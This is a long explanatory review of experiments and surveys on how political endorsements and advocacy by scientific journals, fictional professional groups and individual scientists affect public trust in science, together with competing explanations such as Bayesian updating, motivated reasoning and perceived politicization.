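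In an experiment like this, some people in the treatment group miss the message, and some in the control group already know its content. The method of instrumental variables corrects for this by dividing the difference in average trust between the groups by the difference in the share of people who know. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of the treatment group and 30% of the control group know of the endorsement, and that average trust is 0.5 SD lower in the treatment group. The message has informed only half of the treatment group, so the loss of trust among those it informed is 0.5 ÷ 0.5, or 1 SD. The calculation is valid only if the message affects trust solely through knowledge of the endorsement. That is debatable here, because Zhang's treatment message also repeated the editors' attack on Trump.

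A causal mediation model splits an effect into the part that passes through an intermediate step and the part that does not. For example, trust in scientists might fall because people first lose trust in *Nature* and then in scientists generally. Such models need stronger assumptions than the experiment itself because Zhang randomly assigned the messages but could not randomly assign people's trust in *Nature*.

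Papadopoulos and colleagues concluded, as Zhang had, that the endorsement had a strong negative effect on how Trump supporters saw *Nature*. Their additional analysis gave weaker evidence that it reduced trust in scientists in general. The first finding deserves more confidence because the effect on Trump supporters who learned of the endorsement was large under every method tried on these data. The loss of trust in scientists was small and imprecisely estimated in Zhang's own tables, and it is the result most likely to shrink or disappear in another sample.

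## Experiments with other journals and other kinds of endorser

Zhang's experiment tested only one editorial, in which *Nature* endorsed a Democrat. Trump supporters' reaction may have been particular to that journal, to the 2020 election or to themselves. Other researchers have tested more journals, a second election and endorsers on the Republican side, including a fictional group of park rangers. In all of these experiments, trust fell among supporters of the candidate or party that the endorser did not back. The results for people on the endorser's own side are mixed.

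### More journals and a second election

*Presidential candidate endorsements by scientific journals decrease trust in science* (Syropoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments with a total of 6,281 people. The experiments used statements by five journals from 2020 and three from 2024. According to Pielke's *The Price of Partisan Advocacy by Science Institutions*, everyone read a neutral account of a journal's history and mission, and the treatment group also read excerpts from what the journal had published about the candidates. Only the political statement can therefore explain a difference between the groups' answers. Pielke is a critic of partisan advocacy by scientific institutions, but his summary of the results agrees with that of Syropoulos and colleagues.

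Two of the three experiments are almost certainly surveys that Young, Leidner and Syropoulos described in November 2020 in The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public. The design and the number of journals match, and Syropoulos worked on both the surveys and the experiments. Pielke also refers to more than one experiment on the 2020 election, and at least one of the three must concern 2024, so exactly two concern 2020. The two surveys had 2,975 and 1,000 respondents, so the third experiment would have had about 2,306.

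The three researchers gave more detail in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP). They ran the first survey a week before the election, using *Nature*, *Science*, *Scientific American*, NEJM and *The Lancet Oncology*. (Pielke lists *The Lancet* instead of *The Lancet Oncology*.) Respondents read a news report about a journal rather than its editorial, because the editorials were too long for a survey and most people learn of them from journalists. The researchers repeated the survey with a sample representative of the US population and got the same result.

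These respondents read the news during the campaign, which fills a gap in Zhang's evidence, because he questioned people long after the election. But partisan feelings are strong in the last week of a campaign, and the researchers warned in The Conversation that the partisan mood of 2020 might have made some results specific to that time. The 2024 election, with Harris in place of Biden, was therefore a useful second test, in which trust fell again.

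Two of the five journals, *Science* and NEJM, had published critical editorials rather than endorsements. Comparing them with the other three could show whether criticism reduces trust less than an endorsement does, which Zhang could not test. But the researchers gave one combined result for all five journals in both of their 2020 articles.

### Which kinds of trust fell, and among whom

Unlike Zhang, Syropoulos and colleagues focused mainly on trust in science as a whole. In *Presidential Candidate Endorsements by Scientific Journal Decrease Trust in Science*, the preprint of their article, they divide this trust into integrity (whether science is impartial), competence (whether scientists are able) and benevolence (whether they mean well), and add a general measure of trust in scientific institutions. They found effects on all four measures.

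Pielke reports that, on the questions behind these headings, people who had read the political statements were more likely to say that science lacks impartiality and that scientists' personal values shape their findings, and were less confident that science benefits society. The abstract of an earlier version of the preprint also listed lower trust in specific scientific recommendations and a weaker sense that science matters in daily life. In the 2020 experiments, belief in conspiracy theories about Covid-19 and about science rose. The authors were more cautious about this result, writing that it appeared "in some cases".

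These effects are much smaller than the main figures from Zhang's experiment. In The Conversation, Young, Leidner and Syropoulos called the effect on trust in science "small but statistically significant". The comparable result in Zhang's experiment is the spillover, which was also small and was the weakest part of his evidence. Three further experiments, with more respondents in total than his, make the spillover more likely to be real, but they don't suggest that it is large.

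Trust in science fell mainly among conservatives and moderates. It changed little among liberals, and not by a statistically significant amount. The fall among moderates is a new finding, because Zhang had grouped people by the candidate they supported rather than by ideology. A self-described moderate could have supported either candidate, so some of the people who lost trust may well have agreed with the journals about whom to elect.

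In the 2020 surveys, respondents who trusted science less also said they were less likely to follow scientific advice on Covid, such as wearing a mask. The researchers described this in The Conversation as an indirect effect of the journals' statements, through lower trust. The evidence for this effect is weaker than the evidence for the fall in trust, because people who distrust science may avoid masks for other reasons. Neither 2020 article reports that the political statements directly reduced people's willingness to follow the advice.

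### A park rangers' group backs Biden or Trump

Every real editorial in these experiments favored the Democrat, so an experimenter has to invent an endorser to test whether the candidate's party matters. Clark, Isch and colleagues (2023) did this in two of the six studies in *Politicization Undermines Trust in Institutions, Even Among the Ideologically Aligned Public*.

In their first study, they surveyed 621 Americans, who rated 40 institutions and professions on trustworthiness and on perceived politicization, meaning how far people think political values shape an institution's work. Institutions seen as more politicized tended to be less trusted, with a correlation of −0.76, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Across individual respondents the correlation was weaker, averaging −0.28, because averages for whole institutions smooth out the differences between people. The survey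 can't show whether perceived politicization causes distrust, since people who distrust an institution for some other reason may conclude that politics has corrupted it.

Clark and colleagues' first two attempts at an experiment failed. They told people that a real organization, such as the World Health Organization or a national police association, had surveyed its members' politics and thought that their shared views helped it pursue its goals. This did not make respondents see the organization as more political. Clark and colleagues suspected that people already had firm opinions of such well-known bodies. But Zhang had changed opinions of a famous journal, so part of the problem may have been that the message was bland, since a remark about shared values is easier to ignore than an appeal to vote for Biden.

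The third study used an invented group called Get Outdoors: Park Rangers of America. Survey respondents had rated park rangers among the most trusted professions (4.66 on a scale from 1 to 6), low on politicization, and near the midpoint between liberals and conservatives. About 600 people read that the group publishes hiking guides and gives talks at schools. One third read nothing more, another third also read that the group had endorsed Biden in September 2020, and the rest read the same statement about Trump.

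The endorsement was much more forceful than a journal's editorial. The rangers called their candidate the only choice, printed a pamphlet for visitors to hand out and put a button on their website for donations to the campaign. They also had no expert knowledge relevant to the election, whereas a medical journal can claim to know something about a pandemic. The experiment shows the effect of a trusted, unpolitical group campaigning hard for a candidate, and an ordinary editorial would probably do less damage.

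According to the *Extended Data for Politicization Undermines Trust in Institutions*, average trust in the park rangers' group was 4.61 among control respondents, 3.89 after the Biden endorsement and 2.73 after the Trump endorsement. Respondents also became less willing to take the group's advice or to vote for it to receive public money. Trust in park rangers in general fell from 4.58 to 4.35 after the Biden endorsement, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.077), and to 3.93 after the Trump endorsement, a difference much too large to be due to chance.

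### The vote on a donation

Clark and colleagues then promised $100 to whichever of three organizations got the most votes from respondents: Get Outdoors, a firefighters' group or a dentists' group. Respondents had not heard of the firefighters' or dentists' group. Voting cost them nothing, but it appeared to decide where real money would go.

The reported vote for Get Outdoors was 48.1% in the control group, 35.1% after the Biden endorsement and 16.8% after the Trump endorsement. These percentages must be shares of all the votes for Get Outdoors, not the share of each group that voted for it. They add up to exactly 100%, and the three figures for the firefighters and the three for the dentists also add up to 100%, apart from rounding. Within the control group, however, the figures for the three organizations add up to only 94%, and within the Trump group they add up to more than 111%.

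Recalculated from the group sizes, the share voting for Get Outdoors was about 60% in the control group, about 45% among those who read that it had endorsed Biden, and 21% among those who read that it had endorsed Trump. The corrected figures still support the paper's conclusion. Either endorsement reduced the vote for Get Outdoors, and the Trump endorsement reduced it by about two thirds.

The figures for each political camp do not have this problem, and they fit the corrected totals.

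| Respondents | No endorsement | Group endorsed Biden | Group endorsed Trump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden supporters | 63.5% | 52.3% | 12.6% |
| Trump supporters | 72.5% | 33.3% | 54.1% |
| Supporters of neither | 45.3% | 37.1% | 20.0% |

Support for Get Outdoors fell even among people who agreed with its choice, by 11 points among Biden supporters and 18 among Trump supporters. This is the most surprising result in the study, since one would expect people to reward a group for taking their side. But differences of this size can arise by chance when groups are small, and 600 people split across three messages and three camps average only 67 per group. The groups of Trump supporters were probably even smaller, since the average respondent was somewhat left of centre.

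The firefighters won the vote. As no such group existed, the researchers gave the money to a real firefighters' charity.

### An economists' society with ties to a party

In the fifth study, 806 people read about Economics Professors of America, also fictional, which holds conferences and awards research prizes. This time nobody endorsed a candidate. In two of the four versions, a former Democratic or Republican governor gave the main speech at the annual meeting and urged members to support the party's policies in their research. The advisory board then discussed on stage how the party's values should shape the society's research agenda.

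Trust in the society fell from 4.03 in the control group to 3.41 in the Democratic version and 3.26 in the Republican one. Trust in economics professors in general fell from 3.89 to 3.42 and 3.58, respectively. Respondents also thought students should be more sceptical of what economists teach.

The fall in trust is unsurprising, because a reader who hears that a scholarly society means to fit its research to a party's values has good reason to doubt the research. An editorial on an election gives much less direct grounds for doubt, because the editors have said nothing about changing how they judge papers. The study is therefore better evidence about the effect of openly partisan research than about the effect of endorsements.

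The fourth version tested whether an organization can gain trust by distancing itself from politics. The speaker came from a body called Political Neutrality and Tolerance in Science and praised the economists for their neutrality. The board announced three initiatives, funded with millions of dollars, to keep politicians and lobbyists away from research findings, balance the politics of its panels and fund politically mixed research teams. Respondents saw the society as less political than the control group did. Their average trust in it was 4.17, against 4.03 in the control group, a difference well within the range of chance, and trust in economists in general did not rise either. Trust was therefore easier to lower by adding politics than to raise by removing some. However, the respondents had never heard of the society and had no grievance against it. A journal that had already lost its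 readers' trust might gain more from promising neutrality.

### How much the endorser's own side objects

Clark and colleagues conclude, and say in their title, that politicization lowers trust across the political spectrum. The regressions in their Extended Data estimate how the effect of a message changes as respondents become more conservative. The table below shows the changes in trust calculated from these regressions for a firmly liberal person, at 2 on the researchers' scale from 1 (very progressive) to 7 (very conservative), and for an equally firm conservative, at 6. The changes are in points on the 1 to 6 trust scale.

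| Message | Liberal respondent | Conservative respondent |
|---|---|---|
| Rangers endorse Biden | −0.5 | −1.1 |
| Rangers endorse Trump | −2.5 | −0.3 |
| Economists side with Democrats | −0.3 | −1.2 |
| Economists side with Republicans | −1.3 | 0.0 |

Opposing partisans lost a great deal of trust in every case. Of the four estimates for the endorser's own side, only the liberals' loss after the Biden endorsement is clearly different from zero, judging by the standard errors in the same tables. The evidence that even allies object is therefore strongest for people with mild political views, who make up much of the public, and weak for committed partisans.

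In the economists' study, Clark and colleagues found no significant rise in trust among people at the very ends of the political scale when the society took their side. Each version had only 12 to 34 such people, so the analysis could have missed a modest rise.

In Skeptic's *Can We Still Trust the Experts?* (2025), Clark and Bo Winegard describe a later experiment on a fictional public health society that campaigned on social media for left-wing or right-wing causes. The campaigning reduced overall trust in the society and willingness to defer to it. People with extreme views on the society's own side responded slightly positively, but opponents lost much more trust than these allies gained. People who saw the posts also judged the society more dishonest, more selfish and more likely to harm public health. The essay is an argument against political activism by scientific institutions, and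 it gives the direction of these effects but no effect sizes.

Conservatives were not unusually quick to take offence in these experiments. As the table shows, liberals turned against the rangers who backed Trump more sharply than conservatives turned against those who backed Biden. In experiments with real editorials, only conservatives could react as opponents, because all the journals in the real elections favoured the Democrat.

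### Scientists who post about politics

In *Politicized Scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024) tested whether individual scientists, who speak only for themselves, also lose public trust when they make political statements. They first examined Twitter posts by nearly 98,000 American academics between 2016 and 2022. About 44% had taken a side at least once on abortion, climate action, immigration, income redistribution or racial equality, compared with 7% of other American users.

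The researchers then showed invented profiles of academics to a representative sample of 1,700 Americans. The profiles varied in several ways at once, including seniority, university, gender and field, and used posts modelled on real ones to show political leaning. This variation let them estimate how much each feature mattered while the others varied. Political leaning mattered most, seniority and a highly ranked university raised credibility, and gender and field made no clear difference.

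| Scientist's posts | Credibility, compared with a neutral scientist | Willingness to read the scientist's opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly Democratic | −11% | −10.7% |
| Moderately Democratic | −7% | −4.5% |
| Moderately Republican | −9% | −8% |
| Strongly Republican | −39% | −42% |

The penalty grew with the strength of the posts on both sides, but much faster for Republican posts. A second sample of 2,000 Americans gave the same main results. The researchers also surveyed 135 journalists from various countries, who rated Republican scientists 33% less credible than neutral ones and Democratic scientists only 5% less, which could be due to chance. Many of the journalists were liberal, which probably explains why they penalized Republican scientists more.

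Democrats and Republicans responded differently, which the averages do not show. Democrats found Democratic-leaning scientists about as credible as neutral ones. Republicans generally preferred moderately Republican scientists to neutral ones. They trusted the most conservative scientists somewhat less than neutral ones, but more than Democratic-leaning ones.

In a further test, the researchers used only economists to hold expertise constant, and tested the effects of political research and political identity separately. Democrats trusted an economist who shared research that fitted their politics more than one who shared research on an unpolitical topic, and more still when the economist also signaled being on the left. Republicans trusted the same economist less. Sharing a finding can therefore reduce a scientist's credibility with part of the audience even if the scientist declares no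 party loyalty, which makes complete neutrality hard for anyone who works on a disputed subject.

### Where the results differ

The table compares these experiments with Zhang's. The first two rows concern real journals. Figures for Clark and colleagues are points on their trust scale. Those for the two sides come from the calculation above, and those for the spillover come from the group averages.

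| Experiment | Endorser | Direction | Effect on the same side | Effect on the opposing side | Spillover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | *Nature* | Democratic | Slight rise: 0.11 SD for informed, 0.05 SD for unbiased | Large fall: 0.85 and 0.63 SD | Trust in US scientists down 0.13 to 0.16 SD among opponents |
| Syropoulos and colleagues | Five journals in 2020, three in 2024 | Democratic | No significant change among liberals | Fall among conservatives, and also moderates | Main outcome: small fall in trust in science |
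| Clark and colleagues, rangers | Fictional rangers' group | Both | Down 0.5 (Biden), 0.3 (Trump) | Down 1.1 (Biden), 2.5 (Trump) | Trust in all rangers down 0.23 (Biden), 0.65 (Trump) |
| Clark and colleagues, economists | Fictional scholarly society | Both, with no candidate | Down 0.3 (Democratic), unchanged (Republican) | Down 1.2 (Democratic), 1.3 (Republican) | Trust in all economists down 0.47 (Democratic), 0.31 (Republican) |
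| Skeptic essay | Fictional public health society | Both, with no candidate | Small rise among the most ideological | Larger fall | No figure |
| Alabrese and colleagues | Individual scientists | Both, by political posts | Democrats unmoved, Republicans favour moderate allies | Fall | Not the subject |

The studies disagree mainly about the effect on the endorser's own side. Zhang found a slight gain, Syropoulos and colleagues found no clear change, and Clark and colleagues found losses. Pielke cites a 2018 study by Motta of the March for Science, the 2017 demonstrations that more than 100 scientific organizations supported. After the demonstrations, liberals thought better of scientists and conservatives thought worse of them. These results differ less than they seem to, because nearly all of the same-side effects are small and several are indistinguishable from zero. The disagreement matters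 little to an institution deciding whether to endorse, since none of the experimenters found a gain among allies that came near the loss among opponents.

The size of the spillover also varies. In the rangers' experiment, trust in the whole profession fell by about a third as much as trust in the organization. The proportion was between two fifths and three quarters for economists, and a quarter at most in Zhang's experiment. Clark and colleagues asked about the profession immediately after asking the same questions about the organization, which may have encouraged people to repeat their answers, whereas Zhang put several other questions in between.

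The main counterexample is still the 2017 experiment by Kotcher and colleagues, in which scientists who argued for climate policies lost little credibility. Alabrese and colleagues contrast this with the clear penalty in their own results, but note that the scientist did lose credibility by supporting nuclear power. Most of the endorsers in the table, however, had sided with a party or a candidate rather than a policy. An institution may therefore be able to influence policy without the losses that follow an endorsement, provided that people do not see the policy as a sign of party loyalty.

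## Why an endorsement lowers trust, and in whom

Researchers have offered four explanations for the loss of trust. Readers may reasonably update their view of a journal based on new information, or they may distrust it because it attacked their side. They may object to any political use of a scientific institution, whichever side benefits. Or the endorsement may confirm a stereotype that scientists are liberals.

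More than one of these four explanations can be true. All of them predict that opposing partisans lose trust, so that result, though the best established, can't be used to tell them apart. Their predictions differ on how the endorsed candidate's supporters react and on which people react most.

| Explanation | Expected reaction on the endorser's own side | Who should lose most trust |
|---|---|---|
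| Reasonable updating | Little change, or a small gain | Opponents who did not expect the endorsement |
| Discrediting the messenger | Little change | Opponents most attached to their candidate |
| Perceived politicization | A loss | People who had thought the institution unpolitical |
| Stereotypes of scientists | A gain, as scientists seem more like themselves | Opponents who come to see scientists as more liberal |

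### What a reader can reasonably infer

An endorsement gives readers information about the editors. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how far the information should move them. Suppose a Trump supporter thinks there is a 20% chance that politics shapes *Nature*'s judgement. This reader believes that a politicized journal would endorse Biden with probability 0.8 and a neutral one with probability 0.2. After the endorsement, the probability that the journal is politicized becomes

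(0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.16 ÷ 0.32 = 0.5.

The reader's suspicion has risen from 20% to 50% without any prejudice or faulty logic. A second Trump supporter might also start at 20% but think that almost any science journal would have backed Biden, with probability 0.9 if politicized and 0.8 if neutral. The same calculation then gives 0.18 ÷ 0.82, or about 22%. The endorsement hardly changes this reader's mind because a neutral journal would probably have published it too.

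A reader may also expect the endorsement because of a low opinion of the journal. Someone who is already 90% sure that *Nature* is politicized, and who otherwise reasons like the first reader, moves only from 90% to 97%. Either way, people who expected the endorsement learn less from it. In *Scientific Organizations Making Political Endorsements Can Undermine Public Trust in Scientific Expertise*, Zhang makes this argument about his own data. The effect was larger among people who had not expected *Nature* to endorse anyone, which he calls consistent with Bayesian updating.

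The finding fits, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because Zhang randomly assigned the messages, not people's expectations. Some of those who expected an endorsement may have heard about the real one in 2020 and lost trust then, for any of the four reasons. Those it surprised may have had a higher opinion of *Nature* to begin with, and so had more trust to lose.

*Democratic criticism of COVID-19 models but not Republican criticism erodes public trust* (Dolan, 2020) shows a similar pattern for a different kind of political statement. Criticism of epidemiologists' forecasts reduced trust in science when it came from Democrats but had little effect when it came from Republicans. A likely reason is that people expected Republicans to criticize the forecasts, so only the Democrats' criticism was new information. The study doesn't test the effect of endorsements, because the politicians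 were judging scientists rather than being judged by them.

Updating can also explain why Trump supporters lost more trust in the editors' knowledge than in their neutrality. People often judge how well informed a source is by whether it agrees with what they think they already know. Suppose a Trump supporter is 70% confident that *Nature*'s editors are well informed, and thinks that well-informed editors would back Biden with probability 0.2 and badly informed ones with probability 0.6. The endorsement lowers this confidence to 44%. A Biden supporter may think the choice so obvious that even badly informed editors would probably make it. If this supporter also starts at 70%, and puts the probabilities at 0.6 for well-informed editors and 0.5 for badly informed ones, the endorsement raises their confidence only to 74%. These numbers are invented, but they produce the pattern Zhang found,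 a large loss of trust among Trump supporters and a slight gain among Biden supporters.

An endorsement is good evidence of how a journal's editors would vote, but readers who distrust its research as a result must also assume that the editors' politics affect which papers they accept, or that scientists' politics affect what they find. That inference is reasonable but may be wrong. The article *Trends in American scientists' political donations and implications for trust in science* reports no solid evidence that scientists distort research to serve liberal causes. It cites a study of psychology, a largely liberal field, in which papers with liberal-sounding conclusions replicated as well as those with conservative-sounding ones. Few readers know of such studies, so they have to judge from what they can see, and they can see an editorial much more easily than how editors handle manuscripts.

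### Discrediting the messenger

Motivated reasoning is the tendency to reject information that contradicts one's deeply held beliefs. One form is source derogation, in which people protect an opinion by thinking less of whoever challenges it. A Trump supporter who respects *Nature* and reads its attack on Trump is more comfortable thinking less of *Nature* than of Trump. In the review file that *Nature Human Behaviour* published with his article, Zhang mentions both ideas and says that the two camps' different reactions fit research on motivated reasoning.

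His null result on persuasion is also consistent with Trump supporters defending a belief, since their opinions of the candidates barely changed while their opinion of the journal fell sharply. But a fair-minded person could have reacted the same way, because when two beliefs conflict, it makes sense to revise the one that rests on less evidence. By the summer of 2021, respondents had watched both men serve as president and knew a good deal about them, while most knew very little about *Nature*'s editors.

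A better test is whether people judge the same conduct differently depending on whom it helps. The park rangers' experiment by Clark and colleagues comes close, because the fictional group did the same things for Biden in one version and for Trump in another. By the earlier calculation, a firmly liberal respondent's trust fell about five times as far when the group backed Trump. If liberals had objected only to a rangers' group campaigning, the two losses would have been similar. The result suggests a double standard, although a liberal could answer that backing Trump does show worse judgement. That answer is hard to refute with a survey, which is why psychologists and economists can disagree about whether the same data show bias.

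Syropoulos and colleagues favour motivated reasoning as the explanation. In the abstract of *Presidential Candidate Endorsements by Scientific Journal Decrease Trust in Science*, they write that it can amplify scepticism in people who already think science is aligned with the other side. On this view, those people should react most to an endorsement. Zhang's finding about expectations suggests the opposite, since someone who already thinks science is partisan is unlikely to be surprised by a partisan editorial.

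The two findings may be compatible, because Zhang's is about trust in one journal and the abstract's is about science as a whole. A person may have no opinion of *Nature* but a low opinion of scientists. Conservatives' larger losses do not by themselves establish motivated reasoning, because people updating their beliefs would also produce them. Moderates' losses are harder to explain by motivated reasoning, at least for those who had no candidate to defend.

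### Objections to any use of the institution for politics

Clark and colleagues tested whether people like political activity by institutions on their own side and dislike it from the other side, or dislike it from both. They distinguish an institution's perceived politicization from its slant, meaning the politics of the people who work there.

Their first survey shows how different the two can be. Respondents placed librarians, scientists and Facebook between 35 and 37 on a scale from 0 (nearly all liberals) to 100 (nearly all conservatives). But on a scale from 1 to 6, they rated their trust in librarians at 4.93, the highest of all 40 institutions, in scientists at 4.41, and in Facebook at 1.74, the lowest. They thought politics influenced Facebook's work much more than that of librarians or scientists. People have other reasons to distrust Facebook, but slant had no clear relation to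 trust across the full list of institutions.

A further survey, covering 30 academic disciplines, gave the same result. Trust in a discipline had a correlation of −0.88 with its perceived politicization and close to zero with its slant. In 25 of the 30 disciplines, even respondents who shared the discipline's perceived slant tended to trust it less when they thought it more politicized. As with the first survey, the direction of cause is uncertain. If perceived politicization does lower trust, people will tolerate an institution full of liberals as long as they believe its work is unaffected, and an endorsement weakens that belief.

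Climate scientists have a similar worry. Messling, Lu and van Eck (2025), in *Advocacy*, interviewed 47 in the United States and Britain and found two main objections to campaigning for policies. One is that politics may bias the science, or that people will suspect it has. The other is that scientists who speak on matters outside their expertise misuse the standing society has given them. A reader could hold the second objection and still believe every paper the journal prints. Some people in the rangers' experiment withdrew support from a group that had endorsed their own candidate, perhaps because they thought endorsing candidates was not the group's business.

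Perceived politicization did not fully explain the loss of trust in the experiments. Respondents thought the rangers' group equally politicized whether it had endorsed Biden or Trump, yet the Trump endorsement lowered trust in the group far more, among respondents who leaned somewhat to the left. Something else must account for the difference, and the obvious candidate is which side the group took. In the surveys, too, a match between a person's politics and the institution's slant mattered about as much as perceived politicization did.

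Biden supporters did not trust *Nature* any less after its endorsement either. They may not have seen it as political interference. A science journal that condemns a president for ignoring scientific advice is arguably doing its job, whereas a hiking group has no such reason to campaign. If so, people on the endorser's side object to politics only when they recognize it, and they are slower to recognize it when they agree. Perceived politicization therefore explains the loss of trust among moderates and mild partisans better than it explains the reactions of people with firm loyalties.

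### The stereotype of the liberal scientist

Conservatives on average trust scientists less than liberals do. Altenmüller, Wingen and Schulte (2024), in *Explaining Polarized Trust in Scientists*, argue that this is because people trust groups that seem politically similar to them and tend to picture scientists as liberals. In their view, how conservatives think and what they know explain little of the difference. On this account, an endorsement of a Democrat would lower conservatives' trust by strengthening their impression that scientists are liberals.

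In the first of several studies, the three researchers told 199 Americans about scientists at a research institute. Half read that people often described the institute as liberal and that many of its research topics matched those of the Democratic Party. The other half read the same about a conservative institute and the Republican Party. Respondents then rated the scientists on 14 pairs of words, such as "dishonest" and "honest" or "incompetent" and "competent". The more conservative respondents were, the less they trusted the scientists at the liberal institute, and the pattern reversed for the conservative one. The match between respondents' politics and the institute's accounted for 28% of the variation in ratings of the scientists' morality and 23% for their expertise. The descriptions didn't mention the quality of the research, yet people rated scientists from the opposite side as less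 competent, just as Trump supporters did with *Nature*'s editors.

Altenmüller and colleagues found that conservatives trust a conservative institute more than liberals do. This is compatible with the finding that people object even to politics on their own side. The study had no group that read about a neutral institute, so everyone might still trust a neutral institute more than a conservative or liberal one.

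In their second study, a thousand Americans rated the politics and trustworthiness of scientists in 20 real disciplines, and on average they saw every field as liberal or moderate. Conservatives were more distrustful of the fields they thought were more liberal. In a third study, of 325 people in Germany, respondents on the right trusted Covid scientists less, and were less inclined to wear masks or be vaccinated in a future pandemic, if they believed the scientists were on the left. Both patterns reversed among those who believed the scientists were conservative. Unlike the first study, these two only compared existing beliefs, so distrust may be part of the reason people see scientists as liberal.

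How much an endorsement changes people's view of scientists depends on how many already see scientists as liberal. *Trends in American scientists' political donations and implications for trust in science* cites surveys showing that most Americans, including moderate and liberal Republicans, see scientists as neither liberal nor conservative. Among conservative Republicans, however, the share who saw them as liberal rose from 28% in 2009 to 42% in 2014, before the editorials of 2020. An endorsement therefore confirms what some Republicans already think, but for others, probably the larger group at that time, it contradicts their belief that scientists stay out of politics. By the logic of the Bayes example, a journal has more trust to lose among the second group.

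### Why the loss spreads to other scientists

Most people don't know enough scientists to judge the profession directly. When asked in a survey whether they trust "U.S. scientists", they are likely to think of an example, and a journal they have just read about is easy to recall. If they regard it as typical, their opinion of the journal will affect their opinion of scientists in general. For this reason, Zhang told the reviewers at Nature Human Behaviour that the spillover might be limited to famous journals.

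Readers can also reasonably draw conclusions about scientists in general from a famous journal's endorsement. Scientists compete to publish in *Nature*, so a reader might suppose that its editors' views are common among them. An endorsement by an obscure journal shows only what a few editors think. A reader who thought a journal was an exception might not lower their opinion of other scientists at all.

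Fame cannot be the whole explanation. Clark and colleagues invented their rangers' group and economists' society, so no respondent had heard of either, yet the spillover was proportionally larger than in Zhang's experiment. The names may have contributed to this, along with the order of the questions. "Park Rangers of America" and "Economics Professors of America" sound as if they represent a whole profession, and a reader could easily assume that the members had approved what the leaders did. If so, a little-known scientific society could do its profession more harm per reader than a little-known journal, though fewer people would hear about it.

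Members can also damage their institution's reputation when they act as individuals. In the 1980s, the US National Academy of Sciences never studied the technical feasibility of the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. Frank Press, then the academy's president, told Pielke in a 2006 interview that roughly 60% of the members had individually signed a petition against the plan. Press believed that politicians would no longer have seen the academy as independent and would have dismissed any report from it, even one by a balanced committee. This is one man's recollection, and nobody can know how politicians would have received a report.

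### From stating facts to urging a vote

In 2014, the climate scientist Simon Donner proposed that scientists' public involvement in politics varies by degree, along a continuous scale from science to advocacy. Donner explains in *The IPCC and finding the balance between science and advocacy* that the speaker's personal worldview has more influence on judgements closer to the advocacy end. These judgements are also less certain, since they depend on additional models or decisions, each with its own uncertainty. The professional risk is greater too, because the public expects scientists to be objective.

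For climate change, the scale runs roughly like this:

1. Human activity is warming the climate.
2. The warming is dangerous.
3. Governments should act to limit it.
4. They should adopt a particular policy, such as cutting emissions from coal-fired power stations.
5. Citizens should use a particular tactic to bring that about, such as joining a protest against a pipeline.

The first statement is a finding, while the second already contains a value judgement. Donner illustrates the difference with an example from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. The panel called human influence on the climate "clear" but wrote that deciding whether it is "dangerous" involves values as well as risk assessment. Donner leaves scientists to choose their own place on the scale, and writes that the only wrong position is one assigned by other people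 or taken without careful thought.

Zhang places an endorsement near the top of the scale because voting for a candidate is a tactic for getting better policies. He uses this placement to explain why his results differ from those of Kotcher and colleagues' climate experiment.

In that experiment, in the summer of 2014, more than 1,200 Americans read a short biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr. Dave Wilson, and one Facebook post in which he promoted an interview he had given. The posts represented six levels of advocacy, according to Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests*. In some, Wilson only described new evidence or discussed the risks and benefits of several policies. In others, he called for action in general, for lower emissions from coal plants, or for more nuclear power stations. *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing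 the public's trust*, written by one of the researchers for The Conversation, reports that Wilson was as credible when he called for action as when he described evidence. He remained credible when he argued for cutting coal emissions, and only support for nuclear power reduced his credibility.

Donner's scale alone can't explain the nuclear result. Cutting coal emissions and building nuclear plants are both specific policies, so they belong on the same step, but only the nuclear proposal hurt Wilson's credibility. The audience's opinion of the proposal must matter too, and the researchers advised more caution with specific policies that are unpopular.

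How respondents saw the posts may explain more than the scale does. They rated all of Wilson's statements, including the call for nuclear power, as more scientific than political. If people lose trust in scientists they see as political, that would explain why Wilson lost little. *Nature*'s endorsement, by contrast, named a candidate and almost certainly seemed political. Conservatives in the experiment found Wilson less credible whether or not he advocated anything, which suggests that many had already decided which side a climate scientist was on and learned nothing new from his advocacy.

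The experiment was also a mild test. Respondents read a post about an interview but not the interview itself, so they never saw the argument. Wilson was an older white man, the stereotype of a scientist, and according to The Conversation, women and scientists who are not white may have less freedom to advocate. According to the press release *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), Donner welcomed the findings in a published commentary but wrote that nobody should take them as a "green light" to speak without considering the consequences.

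Later work mostly agrees with Kotcher and colleagues about policy advocacy. Messling and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Cologna and others in which advocacy did not reduce climate scientists' credibility, though it may have affected how objective they seemed. They also cite Post and Bienzeisler (2024), who propose that scientists can gain trust by presenting policies as options rather than requirements. An endorsement can't take that form because it recommends one candidate over another.

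Zhang overstated his case when he wrote that his findings "strongly support" Donner's idea that more advocacy brings more risk. His experiment differs from Kotcher's in many ways besides the level of advocacy. Kotcher's concerned a single scientist and climate policy in 2014, while Zhang's concerned a famous journal during a bitter election and a pandemic. A proper test would have the same speaker make statements at every level of advocacy, up to an appeal to vote for a named candidate.

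### The endorsement and the criticism that comes with it

No experiment has yet separated the effect of endorsing one candidate from the effect of criticizing the other. Zhang's message covered what a journal had said about both candidates, and so did the news reports in the 2020 surveys by Young, Leidner and Syropoulos, as they explained for SPSP.

The four explanations differ on whether an endorsement lowers trust through its criticism of one candidate or its appeal to vote for the other. If people discredit a messenger who attacks their candidate, a journal that condemned Trump without naming Biden would lose nearly as much trust as one that endorsed Biden. If they object to an institution's involvement in elections, the appeal for votes matters most, and criticism of a president's actions should lower trust less. Under the stereotype explanation, either statement could be enough to make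 people see the editors as liberals. A reader who follows Bayes' rule would ask how much more likely a politicized journal is than a neutral one to publish each statement. The answer would probably depend on the subject of the criticism, since a neutral medical journal might well condemn a failure to provide Covid tests but has less reason to discuss a candidate's immigration policy.

Researchers could separate the effect of the criticism from that of the endorsement by showing each of four groups of readers a neutral message, the criticism alone, the endorsement alone, or both. Adding a Republican endorser would show whether the results depend on the party.

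## Public trust and the journals' fortunes outside the experiments

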